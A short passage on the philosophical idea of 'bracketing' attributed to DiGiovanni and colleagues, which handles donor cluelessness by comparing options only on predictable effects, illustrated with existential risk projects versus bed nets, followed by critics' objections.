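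DiGiovanni and several colleagues have also explored *bracketing*, which sets aside the consequences a donor is clueless about and compares options by the rest. A donor may be unable to tell whether either an existential risk project or a bed net does good over a million years. Bracketing then compares the two only by their effects on people whose fate the donor can predict, which favours bed nets. Critics can object that this may leave out almost everyone affected, and that the answer may depend on how the donor groups the consequences before setting some aside.
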